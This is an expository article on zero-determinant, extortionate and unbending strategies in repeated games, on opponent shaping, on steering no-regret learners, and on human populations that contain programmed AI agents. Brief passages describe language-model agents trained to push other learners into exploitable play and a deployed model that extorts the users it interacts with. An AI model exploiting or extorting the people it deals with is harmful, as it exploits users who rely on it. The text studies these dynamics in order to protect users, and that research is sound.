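A zero-determinant strategy is a memory-one strategy that forces a linear relation between its own long-run payoff and its partner's. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced these strategies.

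X is the fixed player and Y is the partner. X cooperates with probability p₁ after both cooperated, p₂ after only X did, p₃ after only Y did, and p₄ after neither did. The long-run shares of rounds that end in these four outcomes are v₁ to v₄.

1. X's overall rate of cooperation is v₁ + v₂.
2. Each of X's moves follows from the previous outcome, so the same rate is also p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄.
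3. Subtracting one from the other gives (p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.
4. Suppose X chooses its probabilities so that the factor in front of each share equals α times X's payoff in that outcome, plus β times Y's payoff, plus a constant γ. The left side is then the average of that expression over all rounds, so αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0, where s_X and s_Y are the average payoffs.

The argument does not depend on Y's strategy. Press and Dyson reached the same result by writing the payoffs as ratios of determinants in which X alone controls one column. X can choose that column to make a determinant zero, which is why these are called zero-determinant strategies.

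Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and let X cooperate with probability 0.6 after Y cooperates and never after Y defects. With α = 0.1, β = −0.3 and γ = 0, the factors match in all four outcomes:

| X's and Y's moves | X's next probability of cooperating | Factor in step 3 | Payoffs to X and Y | 0.1 × X's payoff − 0.3 × Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | −0.4 | 2 and 2 | −0.4 |
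| Only X cooperates | 0 | −1 | −1 and 3 | −1 |
| Only Y cooperates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 and −1 | 0.6 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

So X earns three times as much as Y whatever Y does (s_X = 3s_Y). Press and Dyson prove that Y cannot escape such a relation by remembering more rounds than X or by changing strategy quickly. Chen and Fu (2023) prove in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* that every reactive strategy in the donation game is a zero-determinant strategy, so X does not need a full memory-one strategy there.

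X can also fix Y's payoff, though never its own. If X's degree of reciprocity is exactly c/b, Y earns bq per round regardless of its own moves. This is why gradient learners came to rest at generous tit-for-tat, and a fixed partner can exploit it. With p = 1 and q = 2/3, X gives Y a payoff of 2, and with p = 1/3 and q = 0 it gives Y nothing. Press and Dyson suggest that X could switch slowly between such strategies according to some arbitrary property of Y's last 1,000 moves. A learner that follows its payoff would then acquire that property, even if it had nothing to do with cooperation.

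### Extortion and the learner who gives in

The strategy with p = 0.6 and q = 0 is extortionate because X's earnings above the mutual-defection payoff are a fixed multiple of Y's. That multiple, the extortion factor χ, is 3 here. If Y cooperates in every round, X cooperates in 60% of them, so X earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and Y earns 1.8 − 1 = 0.8.

Y still gains by cooperating because X's degree of reciprocity is above c/b. Y's payoff is 0.8 times its own rate of cooperation, so a selfish learner has a reason to cooperate fully even with a partner that defects 40% of the time.

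A greedier X gives Y a weaker reason:

| X's p, with q = 0 | Extortion factor | X's payoff if Y fully cooperates | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.57 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 13 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

In Press and Dyson's simulations, every learner that raised its payoff in small steps ended in full cooperation, but they did not prove that this would always happen. Chen and Zinger later proved it for a class of games without discounting. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022) extended the proof to players who value future payoffs less than present ones in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*. Their learner has a memory-one strategy, which sets its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and a separate probability of cooperating in the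 first round. It may change these five probabilities in any way that raises its payoff. Against a fixed zero-determinant partner whose payoff rises with the learner's, it can always raise its payoff further until it cooperates in every round.

The proof uses the fact that the learner raises its own payoff exactly when it raises its partner's. Miyagawa and colleagues show that raising any of the four memory-one probabilities never lowers the learner's payoff. Raising the first-round probability can lower the payoff at the start, but not once the other four have risen far enough. The theorem does not bound the number of steps, and it requires a lone cooperator and a lone defector to earn more together than two defectors do. The weight on the future must also exceed a threshold, which is one third in the donation game used here.

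The learner's long-run payoff against a given reactive partner depends only on how often it cooperates, so its size matters less than it might seem. But a learner may not respond to this incentive. With the settings used earlier, multiplicative weights cooperates in only about 333 of 10,000 rounds, so X would still earn three times as much as Y, but the totals would be only about 800 and 267.

### Generous strategies give the same incentive

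A generous zero-determinant strategy uses the payoff from mutual cooperation, instead of mutual defection, as the baseline for both players' payoffs. With p = 1 and q = 0.4, X's degree of reciprocity is again 0.6, and the relation becomes s_X − 2 = 3(s_Y − 2). Whenever Y cooperates less than fully, X bears three quarters of their combined loss.

| Y's rate of cooperation | Payoffs against extortion (X, Y) | Payoffs against generosity (X, Y) |
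|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | −0.4, 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2, 0.4 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.4, 0.8 | 2, 2 |

In both cases Y gains 0.8 by moving from full defection to full cooperation. The two strategies give a selfish learner the same incentive to cooperate and differ only in how they divide the resulting payoffs. A learner's cooperation therefore doesn't prove that its partner treats it fairly. An observer also needs to know the payoffs or how often the partner cooperates.

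*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* draws the same distinction for an experiment in which people played against programs. Cooperating in every round maximized a person's payoff against both kinds of program, but it led to equal payoffs only with the generous kind.

With b = 3 and c = 1, generous strategies that look only at the last move are also partner strategies, meaning that no opponent can earn more than it would by cooperating. A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* notes that most well-known strategies act as one or the other. The extortioner with p = 0.6 is a rival in the donation game, because its payoff of 2.4y is never below its opponent's payoff of 0.8y. The generous player never earns more than its opponent in a match, but it can still do well over many matches.

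### Unbending strategies

Now suppose the extortioner is the one who learns, and the player on the other side stays fixed. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a fixed memory-one strategy unbending if it meets two conditions against every extortioner:

- Both players' payoffs depend on the extortion factor χ alone. Many strategies enforce the same χ and differ in how sharply they react, and an extortioner must not be able to gain by adjusting that.
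- The extortioner's payoff falls whenever χ rises.

The generous strategy with p = 1 and q = 0.4 qualifies. With Y now as the generous player, the strategy enforces the linear relation s_Y − 2 = 3(s_X − 2) between the payoffs. The extortioner enforces s_X = χs_Y. The payoffs lie where these two lines cross, at s_X = 4χ/(3χ − 1).

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's payoff | Unbending player's payoff |
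|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Very large | 1.33 | Close to 0 |

A higher χ moves the crossing point down the generous player's line, so both players earn less. At every χ above 1, the extortioner still earns more than its partner, but less than it would by being fair. An extortioner that adjusts χ to maximise its payoff therefore lowers χ towards 1, where its strategy becomes tit-for-tat.

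While the extortion lasts, an unbending player earns less than it could by giving in. Against a fixed extortioner with χ = 3, it earns 0.5 instead of 0.8. Resisting benefits the player only if the extortioner is learning.

Chen and Fu find several classes of unbending strategies. One contains every zero-determinant strategy with χ above 1 that is more generous than extortion. Another contains the PSO Gambler, a strategy that an optimisation algorithm produced for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after only it defects. It cooperates about 52% of the time after only its partner defects, and about 12% of the time after mutual defection.

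Extortion can also fail more drastically in games where a lone defector and a lone cooperator together earn less than two defectors. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector earns 2 while the lone cooperator loses 3. Against win-stay, lose-shift, an extortioner with χ = 2 averages −0.45 and its partner −0.23, so the extortioner loses about twice as much as its partner. This cannot happen in the donation game, because each cooperative move adds b − c to the total payoff.

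### What is proved for a fixed unbending player

The definition covers only extortioners, but Chen and Fu also prove results about a learner that can use any reactive strategy. The two play a donation game without a final round. The unbending partner keeps its strategy fixed, while the learner adjusts p and q to raise its own payoff.

If the partner uses an unbending zero-determinant strategy, the learner's payoff rises with p and never falls as q increases. A gradient learner therefore moves to p = 1 from any starting point. If the partner is fully generous, both players then earn 2.

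Less generous partners in this class also bring the learner to full cooperation, but the two do not earn equal payoffs. For example, a partner with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 is unbending, and a learner that cooperates fully with it earns 1.4 per round while the partner earns 2.2. The definition of "unbending" guarantees that extorting such a player backfires, but it does not guarantee a fair split.

Strategies in the class that contains the PSO Gambler earn the same payoff as a cooperative learner, but some of them can leave a learner stuck in defection. In one of Chen and Fu's examples, with a benefit of cooperation b = 3 and a cost c = 1, the strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after it defects on a cooperator, two thirds of the time after a partner defects on it, and a quarter of the time after mutual defection. Suppose its partner is a learner that cooperates with probability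 p after the strategy cooperates and never after it defects. The learner's payoff falls as p rises from 0 to 0.2 and climbs after that, so a gradient learner that starts below 0.2 ends up always defecting. It then earns 1.29 per round, although it could earn 2 by cooperating, and the player using the strategy loses 0.43 per round.

Chen and Fu prove that, for the whole class, full reciprocity is the learner's best option whenever b/c is at least 1.62. But a learner that moves in small steps may never find it. For a subset of the class that forgives mutual defection less readily, they prove that if a gradient learner never cooperates after a defection, its p rises to 1 from any starting point.

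### When both sides adapt

Chen and Fu also let both players adapt their strategies to increase their own payoffs, with a parameter ω that sets how fast they adapt relative to each other. The unbending player's strategy is fixed at ω = 0, and the other player's is fixed at ω = 1. For values in between, the results come from simulations rather than proofs.

The two accounts of these simulations differ in emphasis. Chen and Fu report that unbending players can enforce fairness even when they learn quickly, as long as they remain somewhat unbending. Wang and colleagues show runs that start from an extortioner with χ = 2.8 and describe an arms race at intermediate learning speeds in which neither side makes a lasting gain.

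The c/b condition shows how the unbending player can lose its leverage. Suppose an extortioner with p = 0.6 and q = 0 meets a generous player with p = 1 and q = 0.4, and both are gradient learners with equal rates. Each has a degree of reciprocity of 0.6, so each gains by cooperating more. The extortioner raises its p, as the generous player needs it to. But the generous player's p is already 1, so it can only raise its q, and it does so just as fast. This lowers its degree of reciprocity. If that falls below one third, the extortioner gains by defecting again. A generous player that learns much more slowly keeps its leverage for longer, so the guarantee depends partly on how slowly that player changes its own strategy.

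### Unbending players in a population

Unbending strategies do better still when players copy one another, because two extortioners drive each other to mutual defection. Chen and Fu compare the PSO Gambler with an extortioner of χ = 2 in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The Gambler scores 3 against another Gambler and 1.5 against the extortioner, while the extortioner scores 2 against the Gambler and 1 against another extortioner. The extortioner has the advantage in a population of two, but selection favours the Gambler in a well-mixed population of three or more.

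In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) placed 100 players on a square grid. Each player had four neighbours and used one of three strategies: unconditional cooperation, extortion or the PSO Gambler. When a player died, its neighbours competed for the empty place, and those with higher payoffs had a slight advantage. The researchers calculated each strategy's long-run share using an approximation for weak selection and rare mutation, and simulations agreed with it.

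| Extortion factor | Extortioners, without the Gambler | Gamblers | Always cooperate | Extortioners, with the Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 44% | 39% | 36% | 25% |
| Very large | 50% | 39.0% | 33.3% | 27.7% |

Adding a third strategy with no special properties would already lower an even split from 50% to a third, so the unbending property accounts for only the last five or six percentage points of the fall to 27.7%. The model also assumes extremely weak selection and a population without unconditional defectors. Chen and colleagues warn that their analytical method fails under stronger selection, where the three types can coexist for a very long time.

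### Programs that model the partner's learning

A zero-determinant player affects what its partner learns without representing the learning at all. Opponent shaping is a family of training methods that do represent it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known early version, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Instead of taking its partner's strategy as given, a LOLA learner raises the payoff it would have after its partner's next learning step:

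V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters, V₁ and V₂ are their payoffs, ∇₂V₂ is the partner's gradient, and η is the partner's learning rate.

Suppose X has p = q = 0.5, while Y cooperates half the time regardless of X's moves and adjusts that rate with η = 0.1. An ordinary learner in X's position sees only a cost in raising p, 0.5 per unit. A LOLA learner calculates differently:

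1. X does not reciprocate yet, so Y is about to lower its rate of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.4.
2. Each unit of p that X adds raises Y's next rate by ηb, which is 0.3. That is worth 0.9 to X.
3. The extra cooperation costs X 0.4 per unit of p, because Y will cooperate 40% of the time.
4. The net gain from raising p is 0.5 per unit.

The same calculation gives a loss of 1.5 per unit for raising q. X therefore learns to return cooperation and to punish defection. In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, two LOLA learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma mostly learned tit-for-tat and cooperated, while ordinary gradient learners ended up defecting.

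But X's gain comes entirely from changing Y. Once Y cooperates fully, raising p further doesn't affect Y and only costs X money. A program that looks many steps ahead does best by lowering p until Y barely has a reason to keep cooperating, which is extortion. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained a program that treated each whole game as one move in a longer game against a learner, and it learned an extortionate zero-determinant strategy by itself. When two such programs trained against each other, they cooperated.

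In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of how extortion can lead to cooperation. Their agents are sequence models that see a long record of past games, so they can observe a partner changing without access to its parameters. Agents that played only ordinary learners learned to extort them. When agents that extort also played each other, they moved towards cooperation. The c/b condition explains this in the donation game. If two extortioners both have p = 0.6, each has a degree of reciprocity above one third, so each gains by giving more.

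Researchers have since applied shaping to language models. The reciprocating agents of Piche and colleagues come from this family of methods. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained language models that led other learning models into exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma and into better coordination in a stag hunt. None of this work proves that shaping leads to a good outcome, and Letcher's counterexamples cover some methods that account for the other player's learning.

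### Theorems about low-regret partners

Stronger theorems hold when the partner has low regret. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares two ways of playing against such a learner. The first is to commit to one mixture of actions and let the learner find its best response. The most a player can earn this way is its commitment value. Deng and colleagues prove that a player who knows the learner's payoffs can earn at least about this much per round against any low-regret learner, provided the learner has no weakly dominated actions (actions that some alternative always matches or beats).

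The second way is to change strategy over time, and against some learners it earns more. In the following game, each cell shows the leader's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The commitment value is 0. The leader wants to play Down while the learner plays C, but the learner prefers B to C unless the leader plays Up at least half the time, and at that rate the leader averages 0.

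Now suppose the learner always chooses the action with the best total so far, as multiplicative weights nearly does, and the leader plans 10,000 rounds.

1. The leader plays Up for 5,000 rounds. The learner plays A and earns 500.
2. The leader switches to Down. A remains ahead for another 500 rounds, while the learner loses its 500.
3. C now has the best total, because B is still paying off the 5,000 it would have lost in the first half. The learner plays C for the remaining 4,500 rounds, and the leader earns 2 in each.

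The leader averages 0.9 per round, and the learner finishes with 0. Low regret does not protect the learner here, since its regret is zero because no single action would have earned it more.

Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much more a player would have earned by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played that action. This learner would have earned 4,500 more by playing B each time it played C. Deng and colleagues prove that no leader can beat its commitment value by more than a vanishing amount per round against a learner with low swap regret. This is a practical reason to prefer low-swap-regret learning rules when designing an agent to deal with strangers.

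Neither way of playing produces cooperation in the donation game, where a low-regret learner stops cooperating whatever the leader does.

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2024) study an outsider who watches low-regret learners and may pay them. No fixed total budget is enough to steer the learners to a chosen equilibrium if play goes on long enough, but the outsider can do it with payments whose average per round shrinks to zero.

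For example, in the stag hunt from the previous section, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the outsider pays 1.5 to anyone who cooperates with a defector, and therefore nothing when both cooperate. Cooperation now earns at least 0.5 more than defection whatever the other player does, so each defection adds at least 0.5 to a learner's regret. The bound for multiplicative weights then implies that each player defects at most about 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds on average, so the payments to its partner come to no more than 0.15 per round. Over a million rounds, they come to at most 0.015 per round.

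Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the donation game, so the outsider would have to pay each player at least c in every round, forever. Zhang and colleagues also show that steering is harder in games with several stages if the outsider sees only the moves that players actually made. In that case, no constant limit on the payment per round is high enough for every game.

The methods differ in what they require:

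| Method | What the steering side must know | What is proved | Evidence on large networks and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-determinant and unbending strategies | The payoffs and the last round's moves | The payoff relation, against anyone; cooperation, for some learners with two to five adjustable numbers | Experiments with people for zero-determinant programs; Chen and Fu call for tests of unbending ones |
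| LOLA | The partner's payoffs, parameters and learning rate, or estimates of them | No general result about outcomes | Experiments with small networks |
| Learning-aware policy gradients | A long record of the partner's moves | How to estimate the gradient without bias, not where play ends | Experiments with sequence models |
| Playing against low-regret learners | The learner's payoffs | Lower and upper limits on the leader's gain | Covers networks and people only if their regret is low |
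| Payments | The payoffs and everyone's moves | Convergence to a chosen equilibrium | Covers networks and people only if their regret is low |

### Protection and exploitation

The mathematical results apply whether the human or the AI is the one learning. If a company's AI agent keeps learning from its profits, customers who hold to a generous or unbending strategy can make fair treatment its most profitable policy. They do not need to know how the agent learns, but they must keep their strategy fixed for longer than the agent does, bear the losses in the meantime, and recognise extortion. Chen and Fu doubt that people can always do this, and note that they often give up their resistance when the other side has stronger incentives or more power.

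When a deployed model interacts with a person who adapts to it, the model starts with the advantage because its strategy is already fixed. Press and Dyson describe a player who chooses an extortionate strategy and leaves it running unattended. A partner who understands the situation can refuse to cooperate, but the refusal hurts both players and changes nothing until the first player returns. Differences in power also give players more reason to try extortion, and Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* that it readily emerges under those conditions.

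Refusal is more effective if the developer retrains the model on its earnings from many people. Suppose the model extorts everyone with p = 0.6, and a fraction f of its users play tit-for-tat while the rest give in. The model earns nothing from the first group and 2.4 from each of the others, for an average of 2.4(1 − f). A fair model would earn 2 from each user, so extortion earns less than fairness once f exceeds one sixth. If the resisting users instead play the generous strategy with q = 0.4, the model still earns 1.5 from each of them, and f must exceed 44% before extortion earns less. Tit-for-tat therefore deters extortion with fewer resisters, but they earn nothing while the extortion lasts, compared with 0.5 for generous resisters and 0.8 for users who give in.

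Each user would thus prefer that others resist, which creates a social dilemma among the users. Experiments so far conflict on whether enough people resist. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that people withheld enough cooperation that extortion earned less than generosity. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the reverse for long games against a partner that people knew was a computer.

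## Human populations that contain programmed AI agents

An AI system whose weights stay fixed after release is a committed agent, and a company can deploy many copies of it in the same society. Several studies examine how such agents affect a population of people who see how others are doing and sometimes copy them. The people in these models don't plan ahead or reciprocate.

### The imitation model

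Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, set out the usual version. N humans and M AI agents play the one-shot donation game, and any two of them are equally likely to meet. At a given moment, k of the humans cooperate and N − k defect. Π_C and Π_D are the average payoffs of a human cooperator and a human defector against everyone else. Each step has three parts:

1. Chance picks one human to reconsider their behaviour.
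2. That person looks at a random member of the population, human or AI.
3. If this role model behaves differently, the person copies it with the probability given earlier for people who copy success, which depends on the payoff difference and the intensity of selection β.

The number of human cooperators therefore rises by one with probability

T⁺(k) = (N − k)/N · (k + m)/(N + M) · 1/(1 + e^(−β(Π_C − Π_D)))

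and falls by one with probability

T⁻(k) = k/N · (N − k)/(N + M) · 1/(1 + e^(β(Π_C − Π_D))).

In T⁺, the first factor is the chance that the person reconsidering is a defector, the second is the chance that the role model cooperates, and the third is the chance of copying. T⁻ has the same form, with cooperators and defectors swapped. Here m is the number of AI agents from which a defector can copy cooperation.

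Booker and colleagues compare two kinds of AI agent. A Samaritan agent cooperates with everyone, so m = M. A Discriminatory agent recognises what a person is about to do and cooperates only with cooperators. It always matches the person facing it, so nobody sees it behave differently from themselves, and m = 0.

People also switch at random, but so rarely that the population usually becomes uniform again before the next random switch. The share of time in which all humans cooperate is then r/(1 + r), where r is the product of T⁺(k)/T⁻(k) over k from 1 to N − 1. This product equals the chance that one cooperator's behaviour takes over a population of defectors, divided by the chance that one defector's behaviour takes over a population of cooperators.

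### When cooperation pays

In a large population, let x be the share of humans who cooperate and α the share of AI agents among everyone. A person meets a human cooperator with probability (1 − α)x and an AI agent with probability α, which gives these average payoffs:

| AI agents | Human cooperator | Human defector | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | bx − c | bx | −c |
| Samaritan | b(1 − α)x + bα − c | b(1 − α)x + bα | −c |
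| Discriminatory | b(1 − α)x + bα − c | b(1 − α)x | αb − c |

Samaritans help defectors as much as cooperators, so cooperating lowers a human's payoff by c regardless of how many Samaritans there are. Discriminatory agents make cooperation the better choice once their share of the population exceeds c/b, which is one quarter when b = 4 and c = 1. With those values, if discriminatory agents make up 30% of the population and half of the humans cooperate, a human cooperator's average payoff is 1.6 and a defector's is 1.4. If Samaritans replaced the discriminatory agents, the defector's average payoff would be 2.6.

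The threshold is the usual condition on a partner's degree of reciprocity, with α in place of p − q, because a random partner responds to your behaviour with probability α. In a finite population, the exact condition is (M − 1)/(N + M − 1) > c/b. A population of 100 humans needs 35 Discriminatory agents, or 26% of humans and agents combined.

This result assumes that the agents always judge people correctly before anyone has moved. Booker and colleagues mention reputation as one possible source of that knowledge. If an agent misjudges people with probability ε, its degree of reciprocity falls to 1 − 2ε and the required share rises to c/(b(1 − 2ε)). With b = 4 and c = 1, the required share is 31% at an error rate of 10% and 42% at 20%, and no number of agents is enough if the error rate exceeds 37.5%.

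Even a sufficient share of Discriminatory agents can't start cooperation among people who all defect. The agents then defect too, so there is no cooperator to copy until someone randomly switches to cooperating.

### Samaritans as role models

Samaritans influence people through the second factor of T⁺. With one cooperator among 100 humans, 1% of comparisons involve a cooperating role model, and adding ten Samaritans raises this to 10%. Defectors usually earn more than Samaritans, but when β is low people often copy those who earn less.

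Booker and colleagues found that Samaritans raise cooperation more when selection is weak and Discriminatory agents raise it more when selection is strong. Their formulas for 100 humans, with b = 4 and c = 1, give the following shares of time in full cooperation:

| AI agents | β | Samaritan | Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | Nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |
| 40 | 0.1 | Nearly 100% | 77% |
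| 40 | 1 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 100% |

For Samaritans, r is the product of a copying term and a payoff term. With forty Samaritans, the copying term is about 10³⁵, because the extra role models make each step of the takeover more likely. The payoff term is about e^(−102β), which has little effect by comparison at β = 0.1 but outweighs the copying term by a factor of about a billion at β = 1. For discriminatory agents, r has only a payoff term, and a higher β strengthens their effect whichever side of the threshold they are on.

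The table's formula assumes that a population of defectors is stable until someone switches at random, but this does not hold with Samaritans, because a defector can copy one at any time. Only full cooperation is stable under imitation, because no defectors are left to copy. At β = 1 the population would take more than 10¹⁵ steps to reach full cooperation, and until then it would remain a mixture of cooperators and defectors. So "nearly 0%" is too low for 40 Samaritans.

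The large-population equation of Booker and colleagues avoids the problem. For the donation game, it implies that the share of human cooperators settles at

α / ((1 − α)(e^(βc) − 1)),

or at 1 if this expression is larger than 1. Forty Samaritans among 100 humans at β = 1 therefore lead to about 23% cooperation. With c = 1, everyone cooperates once Samaritans exceed 9.5% of the population at β = 0.1, 63% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. The benefit b does not appear in this expression, although Booker and colleagues describe a larger benefit as something that can lead all humans to cooperate.

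They also simulated Samaritans on a square grid of 2,500 players and on networks of 1,000 players where a few players have many connections. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation was high at β = 0.1. At β = 5, the Samaritans did little to prevent complete defection.

The journal version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), adds that if people can tell humans from AI, cooperation rises when they disregard the AI's payoff. In the equation, someone who disregards a Samaritan's payoff copies the Samaritan half the time. At β = 1 and a Samaritan share of 30%, human cooperation then settles at 46% instead of 25%. Each person who switches to cooperating loses c, and others gain b. Samaritans raise welfare by leading people to act against their own interest, whereas a sufficient share of Discriminatory agents makes cooperation profitable.

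### Public goods and AI that mimics people

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, since published in *npj Complexity*, reach a less favourable conclusion about unconditional cooperators. In their game, a central player and k neighbours can each contribute 1 to a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor r (not the ratio r of the imitation model) and shared equally among all k + 1 players. Each contribution returns r/(k + 1) to the player who made it, so a player gains by contributing only if r exceeds the group size. With four neighbours and r between 1 and 5, everyone does better if all contribute than if none do, but each player gains by holding back.

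They simulated 1,024 players for 10,000 generations and repeated each condition 100 times. A player is a probability of contributing, players with higher scores leave more descendants, and random mutations supply new probabilities. AI agents replace some of the neighbours but never the central player. Hintze and Adami tried three policies:

- Mandated cooperation: every AI agent contributes. The total amount of cooperation rose in proportion to the number of agents, but players still began to contribute only at r of about 5. Since a player's own contribution returns r/5 whatever the neighbours do, generous neighbours change nothing about the choice.
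- Owner-set cooperation: each player also evolves a probability that controls the AI agents around it. Players set their agents to contribute and continued to hold back themselves. The agents bore the cost of their contributions, so this generosity was free for the players.
- Mimicry: each AI agent contributes with the same probability as the central player. Cooperation now evolved at much lower values of r.

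To see why mimicry works, let ρ be the share of neighbours that are AI. A player who switches to contributing adds 1 to the pool and brings in another ρk from the agents. The player's share of this is r(1 + ρk)/(k + 1), so contributing pays when

r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

With four neighbours, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 when one neighbour is AI, to 1.67 when two are, and to 1 when all four are. The simulations matched this formula. The formula corresponds to the condition αb > c for Discriminatory agents, since in both models a person's cooperation leads the AI to cooperate more.

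But the calculation assumes that each human has a set of agents that mimic only them. Hintze and Adami count only the central player's score in each game, then let someone else take the centre. If several people share one game, an agent cannot mimic all of them. Suppose a group has n people and some AI agents, and each agent mimics a person picked at random. A person's contribution then returns r/n to them, so r must exceed the number of people. In a group of three people and two agents, mimicry still lowers the threshold, but only to 3, rather than the 1.67 given by the formula.

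The mimicry policy requires an agent to have accurate information about each person, whereas a regulator can check compliance with the mandate policy by seeing whether an agent always contributes. Hintze and Adami assume perfect observation and do not specify how real systems would obtain this information. Their example of behaviour that the law leaves open is an imaginary carmaker, Edison, whose self-driving cars could let other drivers merge even when they have no duty to yield, and could do so more readily for cars of their own brand. Adami argues for conditional behaviour in The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, where he says that standing firm against a bad actor may achieve more than always being good.

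### Does copying explain the disagreement?

Unconditional cooperators spread cooperation in the model of Booker and colleagues but not in that of Hintze and Adami. One difference is that humans copy Samaritans in the first model, whereas players in the second inherit behaviour only from other players. We can test whether this difference explains the results by setting m = 0 in T⁺, so that people meet Samaritans and benefit from them but never copy them. With 40 Samaritans, 100 humans, b = 4, c = 1 and β = 0.1, the share of time in full cooperation drops from nearly 100% to 0.004%, about the same as in a population without AI agents. Copying therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect in the donation game.

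In Hintze and Adami's public goods game, too, the cost of contributing does not depend on what others do. Mandated cooperation should therefore help when selection is weak, if players can inherit behaviour from the agents. Hintze and Adami did not run that variant, and their model differs from the other model in how players reproduce and form groups.

Copying isn't necessary in games where the best move depends on how many others cooperate. In the stag hunt from earlier, cooperating is better if more than a third of partners cooperate. So if Samaritans make up more than a third of the population, a person gains by cooperating even when every other human defects.

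Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, studied the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. A minority of programmed agents could bring about full cooperation in these games, but adding more could disrupt it. In the snowdrift game, each player does best by making the opposite move to the partner's, so one possible reason is that a person gains more by defecting when more partners cooperate unconditionally.

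Network structure can also limit how many agents are useful. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) studies agents with prescribed responses placed at random in a social network. It derives exact formulas for long-run cooperation and shows that an intermediate share of agents promotes cooperation most.

A committed agent can also affect what people think of one another. In indirect reciprocity, people help those with a good reputation and refuse to help those with a bad one. When everyone forms their own opinions, punishing a defector can damage the punisher's reputation. For example, if Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks badly of him, an observer who thinks well of Bob sees an unjustified refusal and thinks less of Ann. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* adds one agent with a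 fixed strategy to an adapting population with private opinions. Limited contact with this agent changes the distribution of reputations enough that people widely recognise justified refusals, and cooperation increases. The effect works through people's judgements of others, so it doesn't require a large share of AI agents or people who copy them.

### Fair offers in the ultimatum game

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* applies the imitation model to a game with two roles. A proposer offers a receiver either 50% or 10% of a sum of money. If the receiver accepts, they divide it that way, and otherwise both get nothing. Strict receivers accept only 50%, while lenient ones accept either offer. The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who copy only people in their own role.

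A fair proposer always keeps 0.5 of the sum. A stingy proposer keeps 0.9 if the receiver is lenient and gets nothing if the receiver is strict. Fair proposers therefore earn more on average when more than 4/9 of receivers are strict. If all human receivers are lenient, reaching that share requires more than 80 strict AI receivers.

Generous AI proposers have the same weakness as Samaritans in the donation game. They offer 0.5 to both strict and lenient receivers, so they give receivers no reason to become strict. At β = 0.1, a single generous AI proposer made human proposers fair, but human receivers became only partly strict. A single strict AI receiver made both groups fully fair. At β = 100, generous AI proposers had no effect on either group.

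The study then introduces discriminating AI proposers, which predict a receiver's threshold and offer the least that the receiver will accept. Strict receivers get 0.5 from them and lenient ones get 0.1. If all human proposers are stingy, strict receivers earn more than lenient ones once more than a fifth of proposers discriminate. With the 100 humans in the population, that requires more than 25 discriminating agents.

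At β = 100, the study reports that full fairness requires at least 58 strict AI receivers or about 8 discriminating AI proposers. These numbers look too low. Recomputing them from the study's formulas with logarithms gives about 76 and 13. One quantity in the calculation is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic at 57 strict receivers but fits at 58, which may explain the first figure. The recomputed numbers are still below the payoff thresholds of 80 and 25, because the long-run distribution depends on how hard the fair state is to leave as well as how hard it is to reach.

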